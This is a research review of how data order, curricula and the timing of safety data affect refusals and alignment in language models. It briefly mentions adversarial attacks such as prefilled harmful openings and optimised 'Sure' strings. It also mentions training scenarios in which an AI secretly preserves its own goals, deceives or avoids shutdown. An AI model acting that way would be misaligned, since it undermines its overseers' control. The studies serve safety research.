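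Hardware differences can greatly change the result of a full pretraining run. When Chang and colleagues repeated one run with the same initial weights and the same data order, the resulting models correlated at 0.844, barely more than the 0.814 for runs with different seeds. In a separate comparison, runs that shared only their data order were no more alike (0.822) than runs that shared neither order nor initial weights (0.823). Any small disturbance, including a new shuffle, seems to make training produce a different model. *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (2024) found similarly that, in Llama 3.1 models trained intensively on a small set of fiction, swapping two samples changed the model's top prediction about 30% of the time, as much as reshuffling everything did.

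Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, also found that the pretraining run mattered more than the fine-tuning order. They pretrained 278 small models on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the seed, and then fine-tuned them on a new geometric task. The pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but accuracy on new combinations of cities ranged from 7% to 50%. When they fine-tuned seven of the models in fourteen different orders each, the pretraining seed explained 90% of the variance. The fine-tuning order made a large difference only for borderline models, one of which scored from 9% to 31% depending on the order.

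Reshuffling may affect refusals of harmful requests less than other behaviors, because safety data demonstrates refusals directly and repeatedly. Chang and colleagues' tests don't measure how stable a model is when its training examples don't make the motive for a behavior clear.

### Seeds that change more than the order

Researchers often report the spread in results across seeds without saying how much of it comes from order. In *PolyPythias* (2025), a collection of 50 pretraining runs, one seed sets both the initial weights and the data order, as do the pretraining seeds used by Chang and colleagues and by Yang and Park. Yang and Park tried to separate the two effects by combining ten sets of initial weights with ten data orders. Neither the initial weights nor the data order predicted the result of a new combination. But they ran each combination only once, so some of the apparent interaction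 between weights and order could be hardware noise.

*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) had already varied the order of examples and the initial weights separately in BERT, an earlier language model, and found effects of comparable size. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the same for pretraining loss in a 300-million-weight model. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0072 when only the order changed, 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed and 0.0082 when both did. With five runs per figure, the differences are too small to rank the three conditions, but changing either source alone seems to produce most of the variation seen when both change.

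In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on identical harmless data with five random seeds and measured their safety. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-weight Llama model had a harmful response rate of 73% with one seed and 82% with another. They didn't separate the effect of example order from that of other random choices in training, and randomness in generating the answers may have added to the gap.

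Many studies of values don't measure the spread between training runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tests 104 combinations for emergent misalignment, but its error bars leave out variation between fine-tuning runs because repeating them all would have cost too much. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trains one model per setting on synthetic documents. It repeated one setting five times, and the spread was small compared with its typical effects of 30 to 60 points, though each repeat also used a different sample of documents. A study can detect effects this large without many seeds.

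Detecting smaller effects takes repeated runs, which require a lot of compute for large models. Chang and colleagues cite a study that pretrained ten 7-billion-weight models, using about 15,000 GPU-hours for each. Repeating only the post-training takes much less compute. If results have a standard deviation of 2 points across shuffles, as in the models Chang and colleagues trained, the formula from the optimizer study implies about 7 runs per condition to detect a 3-point change in the harmful response rate, and about 63 to detect a 1-point change.

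## Easy-to-hard ordering of safety examples

Researchers have studied curricula, which usually order examples from easy to hard, more than any other deliberate ordering. Curricula have had small, uneven effects on what language models can do. A 2026 study of safety training found a much larger effect, but order alone produced less than a third of it.

### Origins

In *Curriculum Learning* (2009), Bengio, Louradour and colleagues borrowed the idea of easy-to-hard ordering from human education. They trained a small neural network to recognise shapes, first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then on all kinds of rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The network made the fewest errors when it spent half its training time on the easy shapes. It also did better than a network trained on both sets mixed, so the gain didn't come just from seeing more examples. In their formal definition,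 a curriculum favours easy examples at first and gradually gives harder ones more weight, until every example has its normal weight. Easy examples therefore get more training in total, so this kind of curriculum changes how much the network trains on them as well as the order.

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, tested whether order was responsible for such gains. They trained more than 25,000 image models, many on a pool of examples that grew during training. The pool started with the easiest examples, the hardest or a random selection. With normal training times, none of these orderings did significantly better than ordinary shuffling. Starting with easy examples helped when training was very short or when many labels were wrong. In the shortest runs, a pool that grew in random order also beat ordinary training, so part of the benefit came from starting with a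 small pool. When many labels were wrong, some of the best schedules effectively excluded the mislabelled examples from training.

### Curricula for general abilities

Language models usually make one pass over messy text, which resembles the conditions where curricula helped image models, but the results in pretraining are still modest. Elgaar and Amiri sorted a fixed set of samples by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency or by the variety of verbs. Putting text with less varied verbs first raised accuracy on one type of question grammar by about 9 points on average, but gave no benefit at 410 million weights. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points. Reversing the verb ordering in a small model removed much of its advantage, so the direction mattered. Differences in training stability between the orders were also smaller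 in larger models.

Dini, Domenichelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of pretraining data ordering*, trained models with 65 million weights on ten million Italian sentences. They sorted the sentences by length or by one of two readability scores, in ascending or descending order. Final scores on three language tasks typically differed by about 0.01 between orderings, less than they varied between random seeds. The lasting effects were narrow. For example, models trained on text sorted in either direction by a score that depends on word length represented word length more accurately.

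A GPT-style model that started with the longest sentences learned faster early in training than one that started with the shortest, partly because it had read more text. At the tenth checkpoint, it had read 56 million tokens, compared with 6.5 million for the other model. Much of the apparent head start disappeared when the researchers compared models that had read the same amount.

*Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports more consistent gains in both pretraining and SFT. Its guidelines include cyclic schedules and variety among neighbouring examples, but a single easy-to-hard sort provides neither of these.

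Starting fine-tuning with easy examples can give much worse results than using random order or starting with hard examples. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes SFT on a model that had already been through post-training. The model scored 55.8 on one mathematics benchmark when training started with the highest-perplexity examples, 39.5 when the order was random, and 24.3 when training started with the lowest-perplexity examples.

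GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, has the model attempt each problem several times and trains it on the differences in reward between the attempts. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) points out that very easy problems may provide little to learn from, because nearly every attempt succeeds and the rewards barely differ. Very hard problems have the same weakness, because nearly every attempt fails.

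### Similarity instead of difficulty

Developers can also sort examples by properties other than difficulty. In *The Right Time Matters*, He, Ding and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on instructions sorted by similarity to the test questions, which came from tasks absent from training. Loss on the test questions fell fastest and furthest when the most similar examples came first. Random order was second best, and putting the least similar examples first was worst. In another run that left the similar examples until last, the loss dropped further once the model reached them.

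These results come from a few runs of one model and measure loss, not behaviour. The method also requires the test questions in advance, so a developer who wants Wren to be honest in situations nobody has foreseen can't sort the training conversations by their similarity to those situations.

*Group-wise Data Ordering* avoids this requirement by grouping similar training examples, with some mixing at the boundaries between groups. It reports broadly consistent gains over random shuffling on 14 benchmarks, though it also describes shuffling as a surprisingly strong baseline.

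### A difficulty score for safety examples

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, applied a curriculum to DPO. Each of their training examples is a pair of responses to one request, one safe and one unsafe. To judge how hard a pair is, they have the model answer the request once before any safety training. A small embedding model then turns this answer and the two responses into vectors, and the score is:

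m = cos(answer, safe response) − cos(answer, unsafe response)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. Suppose a pharmacist asks Wren to delete a mistake from the log. If Wren's own answer has a cosine of 0.8 with the safe response and 0.5 with the unsafe one, the score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the pair counts as fairly easy. If the two cosines are 0.4 and 0.7, the score is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 and the pair counts as hard.

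A pair is therefore hard when the model doesn't yet lean towards the safe response, whether or not the moral choice is hard. A conversation in which admitting the mistake exposes the pharmacy to a lawsuit would come early in the curriculum if the model already handled it honestly. Sorting also can't add such a conversation to training data that has none, so it doesn't resolve ambiguity in the demonstrations.

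Other papers measure difficulty differently. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) uses the gap in quality ratings between the two responses, and *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) scores prompt difficulty and response difficulty separately. Which pairs come first may therefore depend on the measure used.

### A growing pool in three stages

The training program sorts the pairs from easy to hard and splits them into three equal buckets, with one training stage for each. Within a stage, it draws pairs from a pool that grows according to a competence schedule:

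c(t) = √((1 − c₀²)t/T + c₀²)

Here t is the current step, T is the number of steps in the stage, and c(t) is the share of the bucket that the program can draw from, starting with the easiest pairs. Kumar and colleagues set the starting share c₀ to 0.01. A quarter of the way through the stage, c(t) is √(0.9999 × 0.25 + 0.0001), or about 50%. The share reaches 71% at the halfway point and 100% at the end. It grows quickly at first and then more slowly, to give the model more time with each new set of harder pairs.

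Between stages, the program also replaces the reference model. The DPO loss for one pair is:

−log σ(β[log(π(safe)/π_ref(safe)) − log(π(unsafe)/π_ref(unsafe))])

In this formula, π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, π_ref is the probability from the reference model, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The bracket measures how far the model has shifted towards the safe response since the reference was set. The strength of the update is proportional to 1 − σ(β × bracket). At the start of training the bracket is 0, so this factor is 0.5. With the study's β of 0.1, the factor falls to about 0.05 once the bracket reaches 30, and training on that pair nearly stops. Using the newly trained model as the reference for the next stage resets the bracket to 0 and the factor to 0.5, so the model can move about as far again.

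Kumar and colleagues call the full method Staged-Competence. Its square-root schedule comes from Platanios and colleagues, who proposed it for machine translation in 2019. Its stages and reference updates come from Curri-DPO, which Pattnaik and colleagues published in 2024 to make models more helpful. Curri-DPO ranks four responses to each prompt and makes three pairs from them, ranging from easy (the best response against the worst) to hard (the best against the second best). Curri-DPO shuffles the pairs within each stage.

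### Fewer harmful responses to unfamiliar requests

Kumar and colleagues took their training data from two public collections and kept only pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. This left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs, because 82% of the preferred responses in one collection were unsafe and 87% of the rejected responses in the other were safe. They used about 7,400 of the remaining pairs to train versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B, with three seeds for each method.

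The tests used three benchmarks of harmful requests. A classifier could almost always distinguish these requests from the training ones, so they were unfamiliar to the model in some respect, though the difference may be partly stylistic. Before safety training, the models gave harmful responses about 85% of the time. Standard DPO lowered this rate to an average of 23.5%, and Staged-Competence lowered it to 9.9%. Across five kinds of adversarial attack, the average success rate was 37.4% after standard DPO and 20.9% after Staged-Competence. False refusals stayed below 2%, but Staged-Competence scored 0.9 to 3.0 points lower than standard DPO on a test of general knowledge.

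Some kinds of harm each made up less than 5% of the training requests. Together they made up 14% of the training requests but 39% of the test requests. For these kinds of harm, the harmful response rate was 29.7% with standard DPO and 7.5% with Staged-Competence. For malware and cyberattacks, which made up 2.1% of the training requests, the rates were 24.2% and 3.8%.

The curriculum made the model safer on harms with little training data, but there is little sign that it helped more there than elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the gain was largest in the categories with the least training data. That is true in percentage points, since the rate on the better-covered categories fell less, from 16.5% to 4.4%. But the proportional reductions were almost the same, at 75% for the categories with little data and 73% for the better-covered ones.

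### How much of the gain comes from order

The study includes three other curricula that separate some of the method's components. The table gives each model's harmful response rate, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Method | How pairs enter training | Reference model | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Yi 1.5 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Shuffled | Fixed | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% | 23.5% |
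| Sequential | Sorted from easy to hard | Fixed | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% |
| Square-root schedule | Growing pool, easiest first | Fixed | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 13.9% |
| Curri-DPO | Three buckets, shuffled within each | Updated | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 19.1% |
| Staged-Competence | Three buckets, growing pool in each | Updated | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 9.9% |

The sequential method comes closest to changing only the order. It lowered the average by 4.2 points, compared with 13.6 for the full method.

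Not all of the differences behind those 4.2 points are large compared with the variation between seeds. On AdvBench, Llama's rate fell from 15.6% to 8.5%, which is a clear difference because the standard deviation across seeds was 1.0 point or less for both methods. Qwen's rate on the same benchmark fell from 45.9% to 41.2%, but its standard deviation under standard DPO was 10.3 points, so the drop could easily be chance. The sequential method had a lower average rate than standard DPO in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, but these aren't nine independent results, because the three benchmarks test the same trained models.

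The square-root schedule lowered the average by 9.6 points without any reference updates, but most of its advantage over plain sorting came from Qwen. On Llama, it did slightly worse than plain sorting.

The schedule also changes how much training each pair gets. Let d be a pair's rank, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. The pair enters the pool when c(t) reaches d, after roughly a fraction d² of the steps. From then on, the chance of drawing it is proportional to 1/c(t), because it competes with everything else in the pool. If the program draws evenly from the pool, then with s = t/T the pair's expected number of draws, relative to the average pair, is:

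∫ ds/√s, from s = d² to s = 1, which equals 2(1 − d)

These experiments draw each pair five times on average, so the model trains about ten times on the easiest pair, five times on a pair of middling difficulty and once on a pair at d = 0.9. When the schedule covers the whole dataset, the easiest third of the pairs gets 56% of the training and the hardest third gets 11%. In Staged-Competence, the three buckets get equal training, but the same imbalance occurs within each one.

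The benefit of the growing pool might therefore come from training more on easy pairs and less on hard ones, whatever the order. The work of Wu and colleagues suggests one way this could happen. If the hardest pairs include more labelling mistakes, a schedule that rarely uses them trains the model on fewer mistakes. A researcher could test whether the order matters by drawing each pair as often as the schedule does but in random order.

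How much the reference updates help depends on the test. Curri-DPO, which combines the updates with a coarse easy-to-hard order, did about as well as plain sorting on the ordinary benchmarks, but better when the researchers forced models to start with the first 20 tokens of a harmful response. Under this attack, standard DPO models gave harmful responses 45.3% of the time on average, compared with 40.8% after plain sorting and 34.9% after Curri-DPO. For Qwen, plain sorting made almost no difference (60.0% against 59.3%), while Curri-DPO lowered the rate to 43.0%.

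### The missing hard-to-easy run

Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a run that goes from hard to easy. Without one, the results can't show whether starting with easy pairs helps or whether other sorted orders would do as well. The evidence from general abilities is too mixed to support a guess, since reversing the order hurt Elgaar and Amiri's small models but greatly helped in the mathematics fine-tuning. A reversed run would also help test for a recency effect. The staged methods put the hardest pairs last, so those pairs may affect the final model because the model saw them most recently, rather than because it trained on easier pairs first.

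The study also has no run with randomly filled buckets. Such a run would keep the three stages and the reference updates but remove the easy-to-hard order, which would show how much of Curri-DPO's gain comes from the updates alone. For the square-root schedule, a pool that grows in random order, like the one Wu and colleagues used, would show how much of the gain comes from the pool's growth alone.

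These controls are feasible. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) uses such a design for mathematics, comparing easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and random order with the same data and training budget. Kumar and colleagues used 450 to 600 GPU-hours for their 45 main runs, including the evaluations. At that rate, a hard-to-easy control with three models and three seeds would take roughly 90 to 120 GPU-hours.

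### Stronger suppression along the whole response

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the curriculum makes safety training reach beyond the first few tokens of a response. They took 200 unsafe responses from the test portion of their preference data. For each token, they compared the log probability from the model before safety training with the one afterwards:

δ(t) = log p_before(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log p_after(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

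A positive δ means that training made the unsafe token less likely. Between positions 20 and 100, δ averaged 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after Staged-Competence. These averages correspond to dividing a typical unsafe token's probability by about 27 and about 8,000, respectively.

This looks like deeper safety training, and the lower success rate of forced openings supports that reading. But total suppression across all 128 tokens also rose to about three times its level under standard DPO, and suppression between positions 20 and 100 rose to 2.7 times. The curriculum therefore appears to have strengthened the effect throughout, without shifting it towards later tokens. Reference updates alone could produce some of this, because each new reference lets the model move further from where it started. The researchers compared only the full method with standard DPO on this measure, so the contribution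 of order is unknown.

The same issue affects the comparison of generalization, because Staged-Competence's better results on unfamiliar requests may partly depend on stronger learning of the training pairs. On held-out pairs from the training distribution, all five methods gave the safe response the higher probability about equally often, within roughly three points on each model. The methods could still differ in how strongly they learned the training content, since this measure doesn't reflect how much more probable the safe response was. The average difference in log probability was about 2.5 times as large for Staged-Competence as for standard DPO.

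### Larger models and other training data

The advantage of Staged-Competence grew with model size in the Qwen3 family. Compared with standard DPO, it lowered the harmful response rate by 1.6 percentage points at 1.7 billion weights, 13 at 4 billion and 29 at 8 billion. The gap grew mostly because standard DPO left the larger models much less safe, while the rate under Staged-Competence stayed between 2% and 8%. Each figure comes from a single seed, and the 8-billion model's results varied most between seeds in the main experiment. That model also came from a different developer than the two smaller ones, so size wasn't the only difference.

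Results with less training data also varied by model. With three quarters of the pairs, Staged-Competence matched or beat standard DPO trained on all of them. With half of them, it still did better on Llama but worse on Qwen. On a separate collection of 45,175 noisier pairs, it lowered Qwen's harmful response rate from 58.5% to 23.2%, but Llama's only from 72.2% to 65.6%. These results also came from single runs.

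All of the models were trained using only small adapters, which are sets of added weights, while their original weights stayed frozen. Full fine-tuning changes far more weights and might respond differently to order. The main experiments also started from models whose earlier safety training had been stripped out. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison on the normal releases of the three models, harmful response rates after standard DPO were already between 0% and 6.7%. The largest further improvement from the curriculum was 2.9 points, on one benchmark for Llama, in a single run. Adding a curriculum to an ordinary chat model would therefore probably make a much smaller difference than the headline 13.6 points.

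GPT-4o-mini both selected the training pairs and judged every response in the study. It agreed with human annotators on 93% of a sample of 200 responses. The annotators considered 13 of the 100 responses it had called safe to be unsafe, but disagreed with only one of the 100 it had called unsafe. If those error rates held for every method, the true average rates of harmful responses would be about 33% for standard DPO and 21% for Staged-Competence. The gap would shrink slightly, to just under 12 points, but the curriculum-trained models would be about twice as harmful as reported. These estimates are rough because a third of the sample came from models without safety training, whose seemingly safe responses may be harmful more often.

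## When safety data enters pretraining

Kumar and colleagues reordered a few thousand safety examples after pretraining. Developers can also include safety text in pretraining, where its timing can vary by hundreds of billions of tokens. Sam and colleagues found that models were often safest when this text began a fifth or more of the way through pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found that adding documents about well-behaved AIs just before post-training worked almost as well as spreading about ten times as many throughout pretraining. Both studies changed the amount of safety text along with its timing, so neither measures the effect of timing alone.

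### Rewritten pages, refusal dialogues and warning tags

Sam and colleagues took their safety text from the SafeLM project, which Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Pretraining*. The SafeLM team scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and treated each page according to its score.

A Llama model rewrote the pages with scores of 1 to 3, using one of twelve styles for each, such as a podcast or a classroom lecture. The new versions kept the facts and explained what was harmful about them. For example, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The rewritten pages came to about 100 billion tokens.

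The team turned pages with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why. To add variety, they replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names and occupations. They then turned the dialogues into articles about the same moral points, and they call these articles moral education.

The team also added a warning tag, a special token that appears only in harmful text. They inserted it at random positions, whereas the safety verdicts of Li and colleagues appear at regular intervals. The number of tags equals about 5% of the passage's length, so a 200-token passage contains about ten.

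Korbak and colleagues explored an earlier form of this idea in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They trained models with about 100 million weights on text labelled with scores for how well it matched human preferences. These models produced less toxic text than models that learned the preferences only in fine-tuning.

Maini and colleagues tested their interventions by adding them one at a time. They gave every model the same instruction tuning, which included refusals, and then fine-tuned each model on school mathematics problems. Even harmless fine-tuning like this often weakens a model's refusals, so it tests how firmly the model learned them.

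| Pretraining text | Harmful response rate after the mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added, with decoding that avoids them | about 8% |

Training on only the safest pages made the model less safe than training on everything. The researchers think this happened because a model that has never read harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

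They also roughly compared the effects of introducing the tags at different times. A model that first saw the tags during instruction tuning had a harmful response rate of about 30%, compared with 8% for the model that had seen the tags since pretraining. But the first model saw far fewer tagged passages. Its pretraining was also standard, so it apparently missed the rewritten pages and refusals.

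### Decoding that avoids the tag

Decoding turns a model's probabilities into text. In the ordinary decoding that Sam and colleagues used, the program picks each token at random from the ten most likely, favouring those with higher probability.

The tags also allow a method that Maini and colleagues call SafeBeam. It keeps several partial responses and extends each by one token in several ways. For each extended version, it checks the model's probability that the warning tag comes next. It discards the half with the highest tag probabilities and, from the rest, keeps the versions with the highest probability as text. Suppose four candidates have tag probabilities of 30%, 12%, 2% and 1%. SafeBeam drops the first two, even if they are the most probable as text, and chooses between the other two by their text probability.

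SafeBeam works only if the model has learned which kinds of text contain the tag, so it tests how well the model predicts danger rather than what it tends to write, which is what ordinary decoding tests.

### Four starting points

Sam and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens each. The safety interventions began at the start of training, after 20% of the tokens, or after 60%, or were never used. Before the interventions began, the models read only safe pages, which the researchers compare to the way children learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars. They tested these start times with all of the interventions and again without the tags.

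They tested each model after pretraining, after instruction tuning, and after further fine-tuning on mathematics. They chart the harmful response rates and mainly describe the ranking in the text. The table lists the starting points they describe as safest.

| Test | Ordinary decoding | Tag-guided decoding |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
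| After mathematics fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| Requests with an optimised attack string | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

After pretraining, the model that never received the interventions was the least safe under ordinary decoding, which is consistent with the earlier study's result for the safest pages.

The paper reports the mathematics fine-tuning results inconsistently. The main text gives about 20% as the best starting point under ordinary decoding, the chart's caption gives 0% or 20%, and the summary of the results gives 20% or 60%. If starting at 0% did about as well as starting at 20%, this test gives little support to one of the paper's main conclusions, that a delay makes safety harder to remove.

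Starting the interventions early was an advantage under tag-guided decoding, except against attack strings optimised to make each model begin its answer with "Sure". Models using this decoding resisted those attacks much better when the interventions had started late. An early start therefore seems to help the model flag ordinary harmful text but not text optimised against it.

Sam and colleagues suggest that safety text at the start of pretraining may interfere with learning basic language, and that the model may pick up shallow rules for what to avoid. A model that already has stable concepts could connect the safety text to them. They present this as a hypothesis, which none of their experiments tests directly.

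### Harmless requests and internal representations

Under ordinary decoding, models that began the interventions at 0% or 20% of pretraining complied slightly more often with harmless requests than models that began later. With tag-guided decoding, an early start led to somewhat more refusals, some of them responses that stopped because the model produced the warning tag, but a larger share of the remaining responses were helpful. The researchers think an early start made the tag a more accurate sign of harm, so the decoding search removed fewer good responses by mistake.

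The researchers also looked for a difference inside the models. They recorded the final-layer activations at the end of 500 safe and 500 unsafe web passages, then trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups. They scored it by how often it ranked a random unsafe passage as more dangerous than a random safe one. The score was highest for models that had trained with tags from the start. Without tags, an early start helped only slightly. The first and middle layers showed a similar pattern but separated the passages less clearly.

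The tags may explain much of this result. To predict a tag, a model must represent whether a passage is unsafe, and the classifier was trained on labels from the same kind of safety scoring that decided where the tags went. The models with the clearest representations were also not the safest under ordinary decoding. As in the experiments on refusals deep inside a response, recognising harm did not reliably lead a model to avoid it.

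According to a chart caption, the spread in the classifier's scores comes from five training runs. The appendix describes five seeds, apparently for the classifier and not for pretraining. Each pretraining run took roughly 5,000 GPU-hours (32 GPUs for six or seven days), so repeating them all five times would have been very expensive.

### Fewer safety tokens with a later start

The three models that received the interventions continued with them until the end of pretraining, so recency can't explain the differences between them. The amount of training on the mixture with safety text can, because the model that started at 0% trained on it for all 600 billion tokens, while the other two did so for 480 billion and 240 billion.

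A later start also removed other content. Accuracy on a trivia test was 12.7% for the earliest start, 10.0% for the 20% start, 5.8% for the 60% start and 6.0% for the model that never had the interventions. Some of these differences could be chance, since there was only one run per start, but the rewritten pages probably also taught the models facts. If so, the comparison is partly between models that know different things.

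Sam and colleagues reply that their main effects are "not monotonic" in the number of intervention tokens. This shows that more safety text doesn't always help under ordinary decoding, but for three reasons the reply is weaker than it looks.

First, an intermediate amount of safety data may work best. If 240 to 480 billion tokens of the safety mixture were better than 600 billion regardless of when they came in training, the results would look the same.

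Chance could also explain the ranking, since repeated pretraining runs differed considerably in Chang and colleagues' experiments. The ranking is the same after pretraining and after instruction tuning, but both tests start from the same few pretrained models. The versions without tags provide some replication, though they share the same schedule.

Finally, the reply doesn't apply to most of the results with tag-guided decoding. There the earliest start was usually best, and that model had also seen the most tagged text. The researchers' explanation is that starting early reinforces the link between the tag and harmful text throughout pretraining, which depends on the amount of tagged text as much as on its timing.

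A cleaner test would give every model the interventions for 40% of pretraining and vary when that window starts. One model would have them from 0% to 40%, another from 30% to 70% and a third from 60% to 100%. This would keep the amount and concentration of safety text constant. The windows would still differ in recency and learning rate, but if the model with the middle window were the safest, it would be hard to attribute that to either the amount of safety text or its recency.

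### Documents about aligned and misaligned AIs

Tice and colleagues used a different kind of safety text, documents that describe an AI in a high-stakes situation, what it chooses to do and why it rejects the alternative. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. The documents include news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction. An article about Wren reporting its mistake would fit the collection well, although most of the scenarios involve deception, seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

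The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on another 50 billion tokens. In the main experiment, about 1% of the text in both stages came from the new documents. They tested the models on 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. They had generated documents for the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, but not for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook.

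| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with documents | Misaligned choices, questions without documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

These figures are for models before post-training. Guessing would give 50%, because the researchers presented the two actions in both orders. The ordinary model therefore had almost no preference, and the documents about aligned AIs gave it a strong one. That is a large effect, but the documents didn't have to overcome a strong existing preference for misbehaving.

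The effect carried over to questions that had no corresponding documents, so the model hadn't just memorised the answers. But a single language model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and they cover similar dangers. When the team used fiction about good AIs in less closely matched situations, the benefit was much smaller. They acknowledge that this may be mainly because their main documents resembled the test.

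After SFT and DPO, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 13% of the time, compared with 35% for the ordinary model. It still chose that action less often than the ordinary model after another 728 million tokens of harmless fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and Python code. But the documents did not protect against emergent misalignment, as fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice made all of the models broadly misaligned. Training on the documents also slightly reduced ability, lowering the average score on seven benchmarks by 2 to 4 points.

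### The same kind of documents at three points in training

Tice and colleagues then varied when the documents appeared in training. One version trained on them throughout pretraining and midtraining, and another only during midtraining. A third finished both stages on ordinary text and then trained on one billion more tokens, half from the new documents and half repeated from midtraining. All versions then had the same post-training. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the questions with documents, measured after post-training with no system prompt.

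| When the documents appeared | Tokens of documents | Aligned AIs: before post-training | Aligned AIs: after | Misaligned AIs: before post-training | Misaligned AIs: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Very end | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 73.5% | 45.7% |

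Before post-training, later documents had larger effects in both directions, consistent with a recency effect. Post-training removed much of that advantage. It raised the rate of misaligned choices by 14 points in the version with aligned documents at the very end, but by only 4 points in the version that had them throughout.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* cites research by Tice and colleagues as showing that placing such documents near the end is somewhat less effective. In the table, this is true only after post-training, and the gap is 2 points. The researchers repeated the test with three other system prompts, then ran all four prompts on models whose ordinary training text had most mentions of AI removed. The version with documents throughout had the lower rate in seven of these eight comparisons, but in two of those seven the difference was 0.2 points or less.

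Even a clear win for that version would be weak evidence about timing, because it was trained on about eleven times as many documents. The version that received documents at the very end came notably close with far fewer. Tice and colleagues also found that rates usually settled early in midtraining, so even half a billion tokens may have been more than the model needed.

### Midtraining against the very end

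The fairer comparison is between adding the documents during midtraining and adding them at the very end. Both versions started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same half billion tokens of documents. In both stages, the learning rate rose to the same peak and fell to zero along the same kind of curve, so the average learning rate across the documents was about the same.

Documents about aligned AIs worked better when placed at the very end, with 15.2% misaligned choices after post-training compared with 24.2%. This placement gave the lower rate in all eight comparisons, although the smallest difference was 0.2 percentage points. For documents about misaligned AIs, timing hardly mattered after post-training, with rates of 45.7% and 44.6%.

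Even this pair doesn't isolate order, because the new documents made up about 1% of the text in midtraining but half of it at the very end. The better result could come from placing the documents last or from concentrating them. A researcher could separate these explanations by packing the documents into a dense block at the start or in the middle of midtraining and comparing the results with those from the same block at the end.

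The most surprising result came from training on documents about misaligned AIs. One model was trained on half a billion tokens of them in midtraining, and another on the same tokens plus five billion more earlier. After post-training, the second model made misaligned choices 26.9% of the time, compared with 44.6% for the first, and made fewer than a model trained on no such documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad examples may have made bad behaviour easier for post-training to target.

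If that explanation is right, timing does matter, because the same kind of document can help when it comes early and harm when it comes late. This would also fit Maini and colleagues' finding that a model trained on only the safest pages is less safe. But the result comes from a single pretraining run, which the researchers didn't repeat because each full run cost about $35,000. Their error bars show variation across prompt wordings but not across training runs. The researchers also have no clear explanation for why the rate of misaligned choices fell during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, while the model was still being trained on documents about misaligned AIs.

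### Order or content

In a public discussion of the study, one AI safety researcher asked whether the lasting effect came from the order of the data or its content. To test this, the researcher proposed training an ordinary pretrained model on the same number and kind of documents, then applying the same post-training and further fine-tuning. If this model matched the one trained on the documents throughout pretraining, the early placement would have added nothing. The researcher thought a match was about as likely as not.

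The version with documents at the very end comes close to this experiment, and its result suggests that content matters more than order. It had a tenth of the documents but came within 2 points of the version that had them throughout. Because the amounts differ, a full five billion tokens at the end might improve the result further or add nothing. *Constitutional Midtraining* (2026), which studies documents about an AI's principles, also treats curriculum order as an open question, and its title attributes the gains to the presence of the content.

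In reply to the proposal, the team gave a practical reason to use these documents earlier, whatever their effect on values. Later fine-tuning often weakens abilities that a developer cares about, so the developer may want to save the last steps of training for those abilities.

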